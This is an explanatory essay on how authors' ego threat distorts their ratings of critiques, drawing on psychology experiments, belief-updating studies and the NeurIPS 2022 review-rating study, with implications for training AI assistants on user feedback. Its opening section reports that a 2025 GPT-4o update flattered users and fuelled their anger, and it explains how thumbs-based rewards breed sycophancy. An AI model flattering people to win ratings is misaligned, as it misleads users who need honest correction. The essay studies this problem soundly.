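# Separating ego threat from accuracy judgements in ratings of critiques

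## Ratings of critiques, and what can distort them

AI assistants review short stories, business plans, code and research papers, and the people who receive the reviews can usually rate them. Suppose a writer pastes a story into an assistant and asks for an honest opinion. The assistant answers that the ending depends on a letter no character had the chance to send, and that the middle pages repeat the opening. Both points are correct, but the writer, who has worked on the story for four months, clicks thumbs down.

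People tend to rate criticism of their own work lower than outsiders rate the same criticism. This matters for AI because developers train assistants partly on such ratings. The training should lead to better critiques if people mark a critique down because it is wrong, but to flattery if they mark it down because it hurts. Developers can't tell from the rating alone which reason a person had.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. Sycophancy is the term researchers use for an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users when they need correction. OpenAI believed that several changes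 together had weakened the main training signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that the clicks had probably contributed. It did not work out how much of the damage came from the clicks alone.

### How a click becomes a score

Preference data record which of two or more AI responses a person preferred, or how they rated them. In the standard setup, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks one. The developer trains a reward model on many such choices. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and a response into a single numerical score. The developer then trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly.

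The most common kind of reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. For each recorded choice, the training procedure computes a loss, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. The loss is 0.31 if that response led by one point and 1.31 if it trailed by one point. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss.

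If the writer is given both the accurate critique and a reply that praises the ending, and picks the praise, training on that choice raises the score of the praise and lowers that of the critique. Training the assistant to maximise such scores can then enlarge the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows this for responses that endorse a user's false belief.

Thumbs and similar reactions apply to a single response, without comparing it to another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model on "Love" reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot. Each response was labelled 1 if it drew a Love and 0 if it did not, so a response that angered the user got the same 0 as one the user liked but did not mark with a Love.

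Random errors such as misclicks do little harm in either format because they cancel out over many ratings, but an error that many raters share remains however many ratings a developer collects. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about paid annotators who work under stress. The paper's hypothesis has no supporting data yet, but the same arithmetic applies to thousands of authors who each dislike hearing about a flaw in their work.

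### What one rating mixes together

The writer's thumbs-up or thumbs-down combines several judgements. These include whether it is true that nobody could have sent the letter, whether the assistant's tone was fair, and how the reply made the writer feel. They also include whether the criticism helps, which may depend on whether the writer has a week to fix the story or has already printed it. A critique can do well on one of these and badly on another. A critic can misdiagnose a dull chapter and still send the author back to a page that needs work, and an accurate critique can be so contemptuous that a low rating is reasonable.

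Ratings of ordinary AI responses reflect much besides accuracy. In the data of *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a response one standard deviation longer than average was rated 5.56 points higher, with the request and the model held constant, and refusals or disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower. Longer answers may be better, so the first figure is not a measure of error. The evidence from *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in commercial use, is more worrying. Users tended to click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes cluster, and models trained on the clicks tended to reward flattery. These models also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns and too little to the quality of the last response. The team concluded that the clicks were unfit for direct optimisation and kept them as one extra score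 for ranking candidate responses.

A Bradley-Terry model combines all of this into a single score for each response. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if most of the preferred responses in a dataset share a polite tone, the model may learn to reward politeness everywhere, even when it is irrelevant to the request.

### Ego threat and the author penalty

Psychologists call what stung the writer ego threat, meaning information that challenges a person's favourable view of themselves and so gives them a motive to discount it. The classic wording comes from a review of research on aggression, *Relation of Threatened Egotism to Violence and Aggression* (Baumeister, Smart and Boden, 1996), which describes favourable self-views being "questioned, contradicted, impugned, mocked, challenged" or otherwise endangered. The review draws on two theories that often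 disagree. One holds that people want the most flattering view of themselves they can sustain, the other that they want a consistent one. Both predict that people will resist a change for the worse. Experiments with deliberately inaccurate feedback are consistent with this prediction. In *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers’ self-efficacy*, participants accepted overly kind feedback more readily than overly harsh feedback.

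Ego threat is easier to define than to isolate. In *The Concept of Ego Threat in Social and Personality Psychology*, Leary, Terry and colleagues (2009) reviewed how experimenters had induced it and found that most of the methods also threatened people's public image or sense of control. A bad review read out in front of colleagues threatens the author's ego, public image and sense of control together. A critique in a private chat probably threatens public image less, though it can still leave the author feeling helpless.

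Researchers can observe ratings, and the useful quantity to calculate from them is the author penalty. This is how much more authors mark down harsh critiques, relative to mild ones, than neutral raters do for the same critiques. An author is anyone whose work or conduct the critique concerns. A neutral rater did not make the work and has no stake in the verdict, which is the overall score, grade or accept/reject recommendation that comes with the critique. The following example uses invented numbers to show the calculation.

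| | Harsh critiques | Mild critiques | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Neutral raters | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 |

The penalty is the difference between the two gaps, 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 points. The neutral raters' gap of 0.3 reflects what they also find worse in the harsh critiques, so it is subtracted from the authors' gap. Comparing the two groups on harsh critiques alone would give 0.9, because it would leave out that these authors rate mild critiques higher than neutral raters do.

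The subtraction matters because harsh and mild critiques may really differ in quality. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) summarises work by Pranić and colleagues (2021), who analysed 1,313 reviews of papers. Authors were happiest with reviews that recommended acceptance, but the best reviews asked for revisions. Nobody could tell from the authors' ratings alone how much of their preference reflected quality.

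The calculation assumes that a point means the same thing to both groups. People who use the whole scale will show larger gaps than people who cluster in the middle, even without bias. In the invented example, though, authors would have to spread their ratings five times as widely as neutral raters to turn a gap of 0.3 into one of 1.5. A more serious limit is that the subtraction removes any bias that both groups share. If outsiders dislike harsh critiques just as unfairly as authors do, the penalty is zero even though both groups' ratings are biased.

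In *The future of feedback*, Gnepp, Klayman and colleagues (2020) asked managers to recall an occasion at work when they had given or received positive or negative feedback, and to say what percentage of it was accurate. Among the 382 managers in the analysis, givers thought their feedback was accurate whether it was positive or negative, while receivers agreed about the positive feedback but doubted the negative. However, givers can't be treated as neutral raters, because they were defending their own judgement. Each manager also described a different incident, so receivers of negative feedback may have remembered occasions when it was unjust.

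Researchers who have verdicts often measure something slightly different, the outcome-induced bias. This is how much a verdict shifts its recipient's rating of the critique, whatever the psychological cause. Researchers can establish this bias conclusively without knowing whether self-protection causes it.

### Rival explanations

Authors differ from outsiders in more than their pride, and each of the other differences could produce a penalty of 1.2 points.

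Authors who disagree with a critique may simply be right, since they know the work better than the critic does. Gnepp and colleagues point out that people who receive feedback have access to their own thoughts and intentions, which the giver has to guess. There is also some evidence that authors can judge their own papers against one another rather well. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rank their own submissions to a large machine-learning conference just after the deadline, then counted the papers' citations over a 16-month period that began about six months later. Among accepted papers, those that authors ranked first averaged 27.4 citations and those they ranked last averaged 13.8. When the same authors' papers were sorted by the reviewers' final scores, the averages were 25.6 and 17.6, a difference that could be due to chance.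 Authors may still judge critiques poorly, because a person can know which of their papers is best and refuse to see a flaw in it.

To test this explanation, a researcher needs critiques whose truth does not depend on anyone's opinion. If authors mark harsh critiques down because they are mistaken, the penalty should disappear when the critiques are demonstrably correct. In a weaker test, the neutral raters read the author's reply before they rate, which gives them part of what the author knows.

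The effects of money and careers on ratings are harder to remove. An author can lose a grant or a job because of a rejection, and may give the reviewer a low mark in the hope of an appeal. Collecting ratings that nobody will act on removes that motive, but the author may still resent losing the grant. A cleaner comparison assigns the stakes at random, so that the same kind of critique decides a prize for half the authors and nothing for the rest. If the authors with nothing to lose mark critiques down just as much, the prize cannot be the cause.

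Researchers can test the effect of tone directly. Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, had 137 people write a 250-word cover letter for a job and then gave them harsh criticism of it, generated with GPT-4. Half of the writers also received a summary that put the same criticism in positive terms. Those who saw the summary accepted the critique more readily and thought it fairer, even though the harsh original still appeared unchanged above it. Similarly, in *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism*, participants found moral criticism less unfair when the critic stated an intention to help.

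These results show that delivery matters to the recipient of a critique, but not whether it matters more to the recipient than to a bystander. The author penalty depends on that difference, because neutral raters also notice rudeness, and subtracting their ratings removes the effect rudeness has on both groups alike. The comparison still needed is for both groups to rate the same criticism in a blunt and a gentle wording. If the penalty persists with the gentle wording, something in the content is causing it.

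High expectations can also distort ratings of critiques. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2021, another large machine-learning conference. The median author put the chance of acceptance at 70%, but the conference accepted about 25% of papers. Someone who sincerely believes a paper is strong has a reason to doubt a negative review, even if their pride isn't hurt. Researchers can separate the effect of high expectations from that of ego threat by recording expectations before the critique arrives and comparing authors with outsiders who think equally well of the work. This comparison may underestimate self-protection, since the wish to think well of oneself could have inflated the authors' expectations in the first place.

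### Reference standards

Each of these tests compares author ratings with a reference standard, which is another measure of how good the critique was. Three kinds of reference standard are in use.

Ratings from neutral outsiders are the easiest to collect, and they are somewhat informative. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) cites an older study in which editors rated reviews of a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, and reviews that reported more of the flaws tended to get better ratings. But outsiders are unreliable judges. In Goldberg and colleagues' own data, pairs of evaluators who had rated the same two reviews disagreed about which was better 28–32% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Padding can also raise outsiders' ratings. When the researchers added repetition and filler to ten reviews, the average rating rose from 3.73 to 4.29 on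 a seven-point scale. Even the scores for how well the reviewer had understood the paper went up, so asking raters to score accuracy separately does not ensure that other qualities of the critique won't affect that score.

Researchers can test a critique without relying on opinion by inserting known mistakes into a text and counting how many the critique finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 in ten psychology papers, and the AI reviewers caught between 30 and 71 of them. This count rewards a critic who complains about everything, because false accusations aren't penalized, and in Litvak's results the more successful systems did tend to raise more issues. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) addresses this by also having each system review a clean copy of every paper. In both benchmarks, the planted errors may not resemble the ones people make unaided. They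 also pose a problem for studying ego threat, because a flaw that someone else inserted doesn't reflect badly on the text's author.

A later result is something observed after the critique was given, such as the quality of the revised work or performance in a following course. It comes closest to what a critique is for, but it has many causes besides the critique. Citations, which Su and colleagues call an imperfect measure of impact, depend on fashion and publicity as well as merit. In the cover-letter experiment, Yang and colleagues also gave each writer a high or low overall score, chosen at random, and the writers with low scores put more effort into revising. Judging the critiques by that effort would have credited the critics with an effect of the random scores.

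## Laboratory tests with invented feedback

Psychologists who study reactions to criticism often invent the criticism. They give volunteers a test, ignore the answers, and randomly choose who hears that they did well and who hears that they did badly. The managers in Gnepp and colleagues' survey doubted the negative feedback they remembered, but some of it may really have been unfair. With random assignment, the two groups are equally able on average, so if the people given bad results call the feedback less accurate, the reason can't be that it was less true.

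### A bogus test of social sensitivity

Heine, Schmukle and Dufner (2025), in *The Ego's Bodyguard*, ran a large experiment of this kind as a registered report, which means the journal accepted their plan before they collected the data. They told 1,744 adults from a German online panel that the study's purpose was to validate a test of social sensitivity. After seeing one sample question, participants rated how valid the test looked. They then judged what people were feeling from 20 photographs of their eyes. Participants were randomly assigned to read that they had outperformed either 80% or only 20% of a comparison sample.

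Afterwards the participants rated on a five-point scale how well the test measured social sensitivity. They also rated the researchers' competence, the importance of social sensitivity, and photographs of objects such as a mug and a hanger. The object ratings served as a check on mood, because rating an object poorly would not protect a participant's self-image.

People with bad scores rated the test 0.84 standard deviations less valid than people with good scores did. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width, a random person with a good score would rate the test higher than a random person with a bad score about 72% of the time. Everyone had taken the same test, so the gap is a bias caused by the scores. Nearly all of it came from the bad scores. Compared with their first ratings, people rated the test 0.12 standard deviations more valid after a good score and 0.89 less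 valid after a bad one.

Bad scores also lowered ratings of the researchers' competence by 0.62 standard deviations and of the importance of social sensitivity by 0.19. Ratings of the objects also fell, by 0.25, so a bad mood could explain the whole drop in rated importance but only a small part of the doubts about the test.

Some people may have quit after receiving bad scores, which would slightly weaken the random assignment. The final sample had 923 people with good scores and 821 with bad ones, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in seventy tries. If the people who quit were the most offended, the true effect is larger than the one the researchers measured.

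A more serious difficulty is that some of the doubt may have been reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that she reads people better than average, and a 50% chance that the test works. A working test gives the right result 90% of the time, and a useless one is right half the time. Her confidence that the test works should fall from 50% to 34% after a bad result and rise to 60% after a good one. Her prior opinion of herself is enough to produce this difference, without any pride, and assigning results at random can't remove the opinions people brought with them.

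In the example, the fall is about one and a half times the rise. In the experiment it was seven times the rise, which suggests that something besides sensible inference affected the ratings, or that the participants were much surer of themselves than the woman in the example. The comparison is rough because a rating on a five-point scale is not a probability.

### Who doubted the test

Heine and colleagues measured personality before the test. The table gives the slope of the validity rating on each trait, in standard deviations of the rating per standard deviation of the trait.

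| Trait | After a good score | After a bad score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated social sensitivity | 0.19 | −0.38 |
| Communal narcissism | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Narcissistic admiration | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| General narcissism | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Wish for self-insight | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Mindfulness | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| General self-esteem | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Narcissistic rivalry | 0.10 | 0.08 |

People's opinion of their own social sensitivity, the skill being tested, best predicted how they reacted to their score. Those who considered themselves socially sensitive found the test more valid than others did if they got a good score, and much less valid if they got a bad one. Communal narcissism, which means seeing oneself as exceptionally kind and helpful, was the second-best predictor, and general self-esteem mattered far less than self-rated social sensitivity. Rivalry, the combative side of narcissism,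 made no difference to how people reacted to a bad score, although theorists had expected it to drive self-protection.

The researchers had also predicted that mindful people and people who want to know themselves would be less defensive. Instead, both groups showed a larger gap between their responses to good and bad scores. For the wish for self-insight, the slope after bad scores was almost exactly zero, so the larger gap came from an unusual readiness to believe good scores.

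The woman's arithmetic also predicts the first row of the table. The surer she is of her skill, the more a good score should raise her trust in the test and the more a bad one should lower it. The effect of communal narcissism is harder to explain this way, because it still predicted doubt when the researchers held people's estimates of their own skill constant. That favours self-protection, though a single slider is a crude measure of those estimates.

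People with a poor opinion of themselves may find negative feedback more believable than positive feedback. Self-verification is the wish to have an existing self-view confirmed, and Heine and colleagues accept that it may have influenced their results. Heine repeated the point to Dolan (2025) in *Psychology researchers uncover how personality relates to rejection of negative feedback*, saying that someone with low self-esteem may have found a very negative result credible because it fitted their self-view. The author penalty is therefore unlikely to be the same for every author. A developer who subtracted the average penalty from everyone's ratings would overcorrect the ratings of people who already think little of their work.

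### The same behaviour, by you or by Chris

The eyes-test experiment had no neutral raters who judged the test after seeing a stranger receive a bad score, so we can't use it to estimate an author penalty. Another group of experiments includes such raters by giving people the same feedback either about themselves or about someone else.

Green, Sedikides and Gregg, in *Forgotten but not Gone*, had 178 students read 32 short descriptions of behaviour, such as refusing to lend class notes to a friend who was ill. Half imagined that people who knew them well had described them this way. The other half read the descriptions as being about someone named Chris. Some behaviours concerned kindness and trustworthiness, which earlier groups of students had called central to who they are. The rest concerned modesty and not complaining, which those earlier groups cared about less. After a short distraction,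 the students wrote down every behaviour they could remember.

Students who read about themselves remembered the unkind and untrustworthy behaviours less well than the kind and trustworthy ones. They also remembered these negative behaviours less well than students who read about Chris did. The researchers call this mnemic neglect. As with the author penalty, the comparison with a stranger controls for how memorable unkind acts are in general.

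When the students saw the 32 behaviours again among 32 new ones, they recognised the threatening ones just as well as the others, so the memories weren't lost. In an earlier experiment that Green and colleagues describe, the neglect appeared when people had eight seconds to read each behaviour but not when they had two. The most likely explanation is that people notice an unwelcome statement and then avoid dwelling on it. An author who rates a critique from memory may therefore be rating a kinder version than the one they received, which is a reason to collect ratings with the text on the screen.

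However, readers know a great deal about themselves and nothing about Chris. A student who has often lent her notes to sick friends has grounds for dismissing the description, and people probably spend little thought on statements they believe to be false. This reading fits another experiment in the series, in which participants remembered a behaviour better if they had considered why it described them, and worse if they had considered why it didn't. Swapping "you" for "Chris" changes both the threat and the reader's knowledge, and authors and outsiders differ in the same two ways. The experiments measured memory, not how accurate the students thought the descriptions were.

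### Bad news of known reliability

To remove reasonable doubt about the feedback, economists tell participants exactly how reliable it is, then compare their reactions with those implied by probability theory.

In a typical version, people take an intelligence test and state the probability that they scored in the top half of their group. The payment rules make the honest answer the most profitable. The experimenter then gives each person a signal, "top half" or "bottom half", that is correct two times out of three. If p is the earlier belief and q the reliability of the signal, Bayes' rule gives the new belief after good news:

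p′ = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

After bad news, q and 1 − q swap places. With q at two thirds, someone who starts at 60% should go up to 75% after good news and down to 43% after bad. Someone who goes up to 75% but down only to 55% has given the bad news too little weight. They can't justify this by saying the source was unreliable, because they knew how often it was right.

Two early experiments found that people respond differently to good and bad news about themselves. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave people information about their intelligence and looks. People updated their beliefs after good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires. After bad news, they largely ignored the strength of the evidence, reacted much less predictably, and became reluctant to learn more. In *Managing Self-Confidence* (Möbius and colleagues, 2022), people gave good news about their ability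 more weight than bad news, but updated too little in response to either. Both teams also ran a control version with nothing personal at stake. In Eil and Rao's control, people treated good and bad news alike, and in Möbius and colleagues' control, the biases were much weaker.

Later results have been contradictory. *Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) compared news about people's own ability, news about money and neutral news, and found the same departures from Bayes' rule in all three. On that evidence, lopsided updating isn't a sign of ego threat. In *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018) gave 297 students six signals on each of three tasks. When a task mattered more to the students' field of study, they changed their beliefs less after any signal, but no more lopsidedly. The paper lists four other projects that found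 no overweighting of good news, including two in which people gave more weight to bad news.

Buser and colleagues' data weakly suggest self-protection. Students revised their confidence in the wrong direction about a tenth of the time, for instance becoming more confident after a bad signal, and did so about twice as often after bad signals as after good ones. But they were also more likely to ignore good signals. Students who adjusted too little on one task tended to do so on the others, but differences in how they responded to good and bad signals were not consistent across tasks, which makes it hard to sort people into defensive and undefensive raters.

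One reason for the disagreement may be that most experimenters compared different events. A person's intelligence score matters more to the ego than a neutral event, but the two also differ in other ways, such as how sure people are beforehand. Drobner and Goerg (2022), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, kept the event the same and changed only how much it mattered. Their 419 participants took an intelligence test and stated their beliefs. A random half then read an article about how well such tests predict income and health, and the rest read one disputing whether the tests measure intelligence at all. Everyone then received two signals. Those who had read that the tests matter ended up 4.8 percentage points more confident of being in the top half than the others, and only they gave good news extra weight.

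This is the best evidence in the group that ego threat itself distorts how people take in feedback, because the signals were equally reliable and everyone knew how reliable they were. The distortion is modest, but an article about intelligence tests probably changes how much people care less than four months of work on a story would. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, also found strongly lopsided updating, using a new kind of control condition. Pleasant news alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause the distortion. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024), more than 1,500 people judged news about topics such as cancer survival and infant mortality, and they trusted good news no more than bad.

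Whether people expect to learn the truth may also affect how they react to feedback. Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, re-analysed an earlier experiment by Drobner in which 200 students received a signal about their rank on an intelligence test. Half knew that they would see their true rank at the end, and half knew that they never would. Among students who did not expect to find out, the size of the change in belief followed Bayes' rule fairly well after good news (a slope of 0.67, where 1 is perfect) and hardly at all after bad news (0.08). Among those who expected to find out, the slopes were 0.53 after good news and 0.65 after bad news, with no sign that they favoured good news. Several of the estimates lost statistical significance when Batmanov and Grigoryeva dropped students who had made basic errors, perhaps because the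 remaining sample was small.

If the result holds, the effect should vary with the kind of work under review. A programmer who is told that a function fails on empty input can run it and see, but a short story writer has no comparable test of whether an ending works, and so is freer to believe the more flattering view.

### When bad news gets through

People sometimes change their opinion of themselves more after a disappointing score than after a pleasing one. Psychologists found this when they gave volunteers scores on spatial puzzles and on the same kind of eyes test that Heine and colleagues used, then asked them to rate their own ability again. On the eyes test, it happened whether or not the volunteers had just read that the skill can be trained.

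This is compatible with the finding that people call a test invalid when it gives them a bad score, because someone can believe bad feedback and lower their opinion of themselves while still resenting the test and rating it poorly. Drobner and Goerg observed something similar. The more bad signals participants drew, the less relevant they called the intelligence test and the less effort they said they had put into it. An exploratory analysis suggested that this came mostly from the minority who had updated their beliefs pessimistically, since those who kept an optimistic view of their rank had less need to belittle the test.

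Ratings can therefore be a worse guide to a critique's effect than they seem. A writer who clicks thumbs down on the remark about the undelivered letter may still fix the problem in the manuscript right away.

### Scores without reasons

A percentile or a "bottom half" signal gives its recipient nothing to check, whereas the writer can check the last chapter to see whether any character had the chance to send the letter. Reasons might reduce self-protection, since it is awkward to call a remark wrong with the page open in front of you. They might also increase it, because the writer can dispute each reason and use one weak point as an excuse to reject the whole critique. None of these experiments compared a bare score with a score that came with reasons, so the size of the effect in reviews can't be assumed to be the same as in the eyes test.

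The volunteers also had little invested, having spent only a few minutes on a test they hadn't designed, in a skill they might never have thought about. Heine and colleagues found the strongest doubts among people who prided themselves on that skill, which suggests that authors would be more defensive about work they care about. But the researchers tested only one skill and say that others need testing to be sure.

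A draft can be repaired, however, while a low score for social sensitivity sounds like a fact about one's character. In another experiment that Green and colleagues describe, people neglected threatening feedback when they had read that the traits were fixed for life, but not when they had read that the traits could change. The volunteers who rated their ability again after the eyes test showed no such difference, so it's unclear how much the prospect of improvement helps.

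Researchers can't easily use invented critiques of real work to find out how authors treat criticism that may well be correct. They can assign an overall score at random, as Yang and colleagues did with their cover letters, but a randomly assigned criticism will usually be false, and an author who gives it a low rating will be right. Researchers instead have to take critiques that authors actually received and ask outsiders to rate the same ones.

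## NeurIPS 2022: authors and outsiders rate the same reviews

Peer review at scientific conferences lets researchers compare how authors and outsiders rate the same critiques. Each paper receives several critiques, usually with a score or recommendation, and outsiders can read the same paper and critiques as the author. Goldberg and colleagues made this comparison at NeurIPS 2022, where thousands of authors and outsiders rated reviews of the conference's papers.

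### Earlier surveys of authors

Researchers have surveyed authors about their reviews since at least 1990, and have repeatedly found that authors prefer favourable ones. Kühne, Böhm and Yue (2010), in *Reviewing the Reviewers*, surveyed authors just after a computer science conference had announced its decisions. The 39 who answered rated 175 reviews. Their ratings of a review's overall quality correlated at 0.59 with the score the review gave their paper, and their ratings of its helpfulness at 0.36. The conference's final decision mattered less (0.24), so these authors did distinguish between reviewers who had supported them and those who hadn't. In *Peer Review of Reviewers*, a survey of 193 authors at 13 journals, opinions of the reviewers' competence depended strongly on the final decision.

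Kühne and colleagues suggested rewarding reviewers by the author's rating of the review minus the score the reviewer gave the paper. This overcorrected in their own data, where the rewards had a correlation of −0.33 with the scores, so a reviewer could have gained by scoring papers lower. Two of the NeurIPS researchers have since helped devise a more careful statistical correction.

Authors' preference for favourable reviews would be harmless if those reviews were better. Pranić, Malički and colleagues (2021), in *Is the quality of reviews reflected in editors' and authors' satisfaction*, examined this at 12 journals by scoring reviews with a standard review-quality instrument. *What do authors and editors think about peer-review?*, an abstract from the same project by Pranić, Mehmani and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.43 between authors' satisfaction and the reviewer's recommendation,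 but no association between the recommendation and the quality score. Pranić, Marušić and Malički report that satisfaction was not associated with the quality score either, and warn that an instrument suited to one field may not suit another. The NeurIPS study instead used the judgement of people in the author's field.

### Who rated the reviews

NeurIPS 2022 received 9,634 papers. During the reviewing period, Goldberg and colleagues invited four kinds of people to rate reviews without pay.

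| Evaluators | Number | Reviews they rated |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3,429 | All reviews of up to two of their own papers |
| Paper reviewers | 2,395 | Other people's reviews of a paper they had also reviewed |
| Meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers | 493 | Reviews of one paper they were overseeing |
| External reviewers | 1,423 | All reviews of one paper they had not handled |

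Together they made 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. Everyone received the paper and the full review, including the reviewer's scores.

Evaluators rated each review's overall quality from 1 to 7. Goldberg and colleagues explained on the form that a 1 might be a generic review that would fit any paper, and a 7 might be an excellent review that also helps the authors make a real improvement or supplies unique information crucial for the decision. Evaluators also marked, from −2 to 2, how far they agreed with four statements: that the review showed an adequate understanding of the paper, covered the required aspects, supported its evaluations well, and gave constructive feedback.

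The authors had read their reviews by then, but the conference hadn't yet announced which papers it would accept. Authors could still resent a hostile review, but marking it down couldn't improve their chances, because the ratings affected neither the reviewers nor the papers.

External reviewers come closest to neutral raters. Paper reviewers had already judged the paper themselves, and may have thought less of a colleague who reached the opposite verdict. But some of them had recommended acceptance and others rejection, so this shouldn't produce a general preference for favourable reviews. When the researchers plotted ratings of reviews against the scores those reviews gave, authors' ratings clearly rose with the score, while none of the three non-author groups showed a strong trend in either direction.

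### Matching the reviews

The plot alone doesn't settle the matter. Favourable reviews may have been longer, and authors who received many of them may have been more generous raters in general. Goldberg and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of reviews that differed in their verdict but were otherwise as alike as possible. A pair had to meet three conditions:

1. The same author rated both reviews, and both concerned the same paper. One recommended at least a weak acceptance, the other a weak rejection or worse.
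2. The longer review was at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter one.
3. At least two non-authors had rated each review, and their average ratings of the two reviews were within one point of each other on the seven-point scale.

The first condition removes differences between strict and lenient authors and between strong and weak papers. The second controls for length, which can raise ratings by itself. The third uses the non-authors' ratings as a proxy for the true quality of the reviews, which nobody knows.

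The search produced 418 pairs. Goldberg and colleagues report that authors rated the "accept" reviews 4.65 on average and the "reject" reviews 3.24, a gap of 1.41 points.

The researchers also calculated how often an author rated the accept review above the reject review, counting a tie as half. The result was 0.82, where 0.5 would mean no preference. For example, if authors rated the accept review higher in 76 of 100 pairs, lower in 12 and the same in 12, the result would be 0.82. The 95% confidence interval (0.79 to 0.85) is well above 0.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the preference.

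| Rating | Gap in favour of accept reviews | How often the accept review was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 7) | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| Understanding (−2 to 2) | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Coverage (−2 to 2) | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Substantiation (−2 to 2) | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| Constructiveness (−2 to 2) | 1.15 | 0.77 |

The four criteria are rated on a shorter scale, and their gaps are slightly larger than the gap in overall quality when each is measured as a share of its scale's range. The gap in substantiation covers 32% of the range, compared with 23% for overall quality. A developer therefore can't expect to avoid the bias by replacing a single thumbs-up with more specific questions.

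### What the matching leaves open

The author penalty is the authors' gap minus the non-authors' gap. The third condition limits the non-authors' gap to one point in any pair. The penalty would be 1.41 if non-authors had no preference on average, and still 0.41 if they had preferred the accept review by a full point every time. The true figure is probably much closer to 1.41, because non-authors' ratings hardly depended on the verdict in the data as a whole, and there is no obvious reason for the remaining differences within pairs to favour accept reviews.

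Two ratings are a shaky measure of quality, however. Goldberg and colleagues estimated how shaky with a simple model, in which the rating that evaluator j gives to review i is a sum of three parts:

y(i, j) = f(i) + b(j) + e(i, j)

In this model, f is the quality of the review, b is the evaluator's personal offset (how lenient or harsh they are in general), and e is whatever is peculiar to that one rating. The variance of b was 0.78 times the variance of f among authors, and about 0.45 times in each of the other groups. A typical offset was about 0.67 points on the rating scale for an author and about 0.51 points for a non-author.

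Authors thus look less consistent with one another than outsiders do, but the same bias may explain part of this difference. The model doesn't include the verdict of each review, so if all the reviews of a paper are hostile and its author rates them all poorly, the model counts the author as a harsh rater.

The model's estimates also imply that, if different people rate each review, about half of the variation in an average of two non-authors' ratings is noise. Two reviews with average ratings within a point of each other may therefore differ by more than that in quality. This would inflate the gap if reviews recommending acceptance were generally better, but the non-authors' ratings provide little evidence that they were.

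Participation was voluntary, but that matters less here than in most surveys. An author who signed up because they were unhappy with peer review would presumably mark down both reviews in a pair, leaving the gap between them unchanged. The gap would be too large only if people with a grudge against one particular reviewer were more likely to take part.

The pairs also come from an unusual set of papers, because only papers whose reviewers disagreed were included. Each author therefore had a favourable review to compare with the hostile one. The writer who asked an AI assistant about a short story received only one critique, and might have found it harder to dismiss. However, the comparison also excludes papers that every reviewer wanted to reject, and their authors may have been the most defensive.

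The study also did not assign verdicts at random, so a reject review differs from an accept review in its comments as well as its recommendation. The 1.41 points may reflect dislike of either. Kühne and colleagues had already noted that the two are hard to separate when authors can see both, which is why some later designs hide the verdict.

High expectations could produce the same gap, and NeurIPS authors certainly had them the year before. Comparing two ratings by the same author doesn't remove the effect of those expectations. The study is therefore good evidence that outcomes bias authors' ratings, but it can't show how much of the bias comes from wounded pride and how much from honest overconfidence.

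### The case that authors know better

The authors' ratings also have a more favourable explanation. Kühne and colleagues argue that ultimately only authors can judge the quality and helpfulness of a review. The strongest version of this argument is that reviewers make factual mistakes about papers that lead them to recommend rejection, and that authors are most likely to notice these mistakes.

Reviewers do make mistakes. For *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students checked the reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses reviewers listed were wrong or rested on a false premise, and that the papers already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition, leaving out errors of judgement and counting only statements about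 a paper that the paper doesn't support. By that definition, 4.8% of comments on language-processing papers and 2.5% of comments on natural-science papers contained an error. These figures combine reviews by people and by AI systems.

One reviewer in Song and colleagues' data complained that the researchers had tested their technique only on Gopher, a language model that isn't publicly available, but an appendix to the paper also reported results for a public model. Someone who had written the paper would spot the mistake immediately, while an outsider who had skimmed the main text could easily agree with the reviewer.

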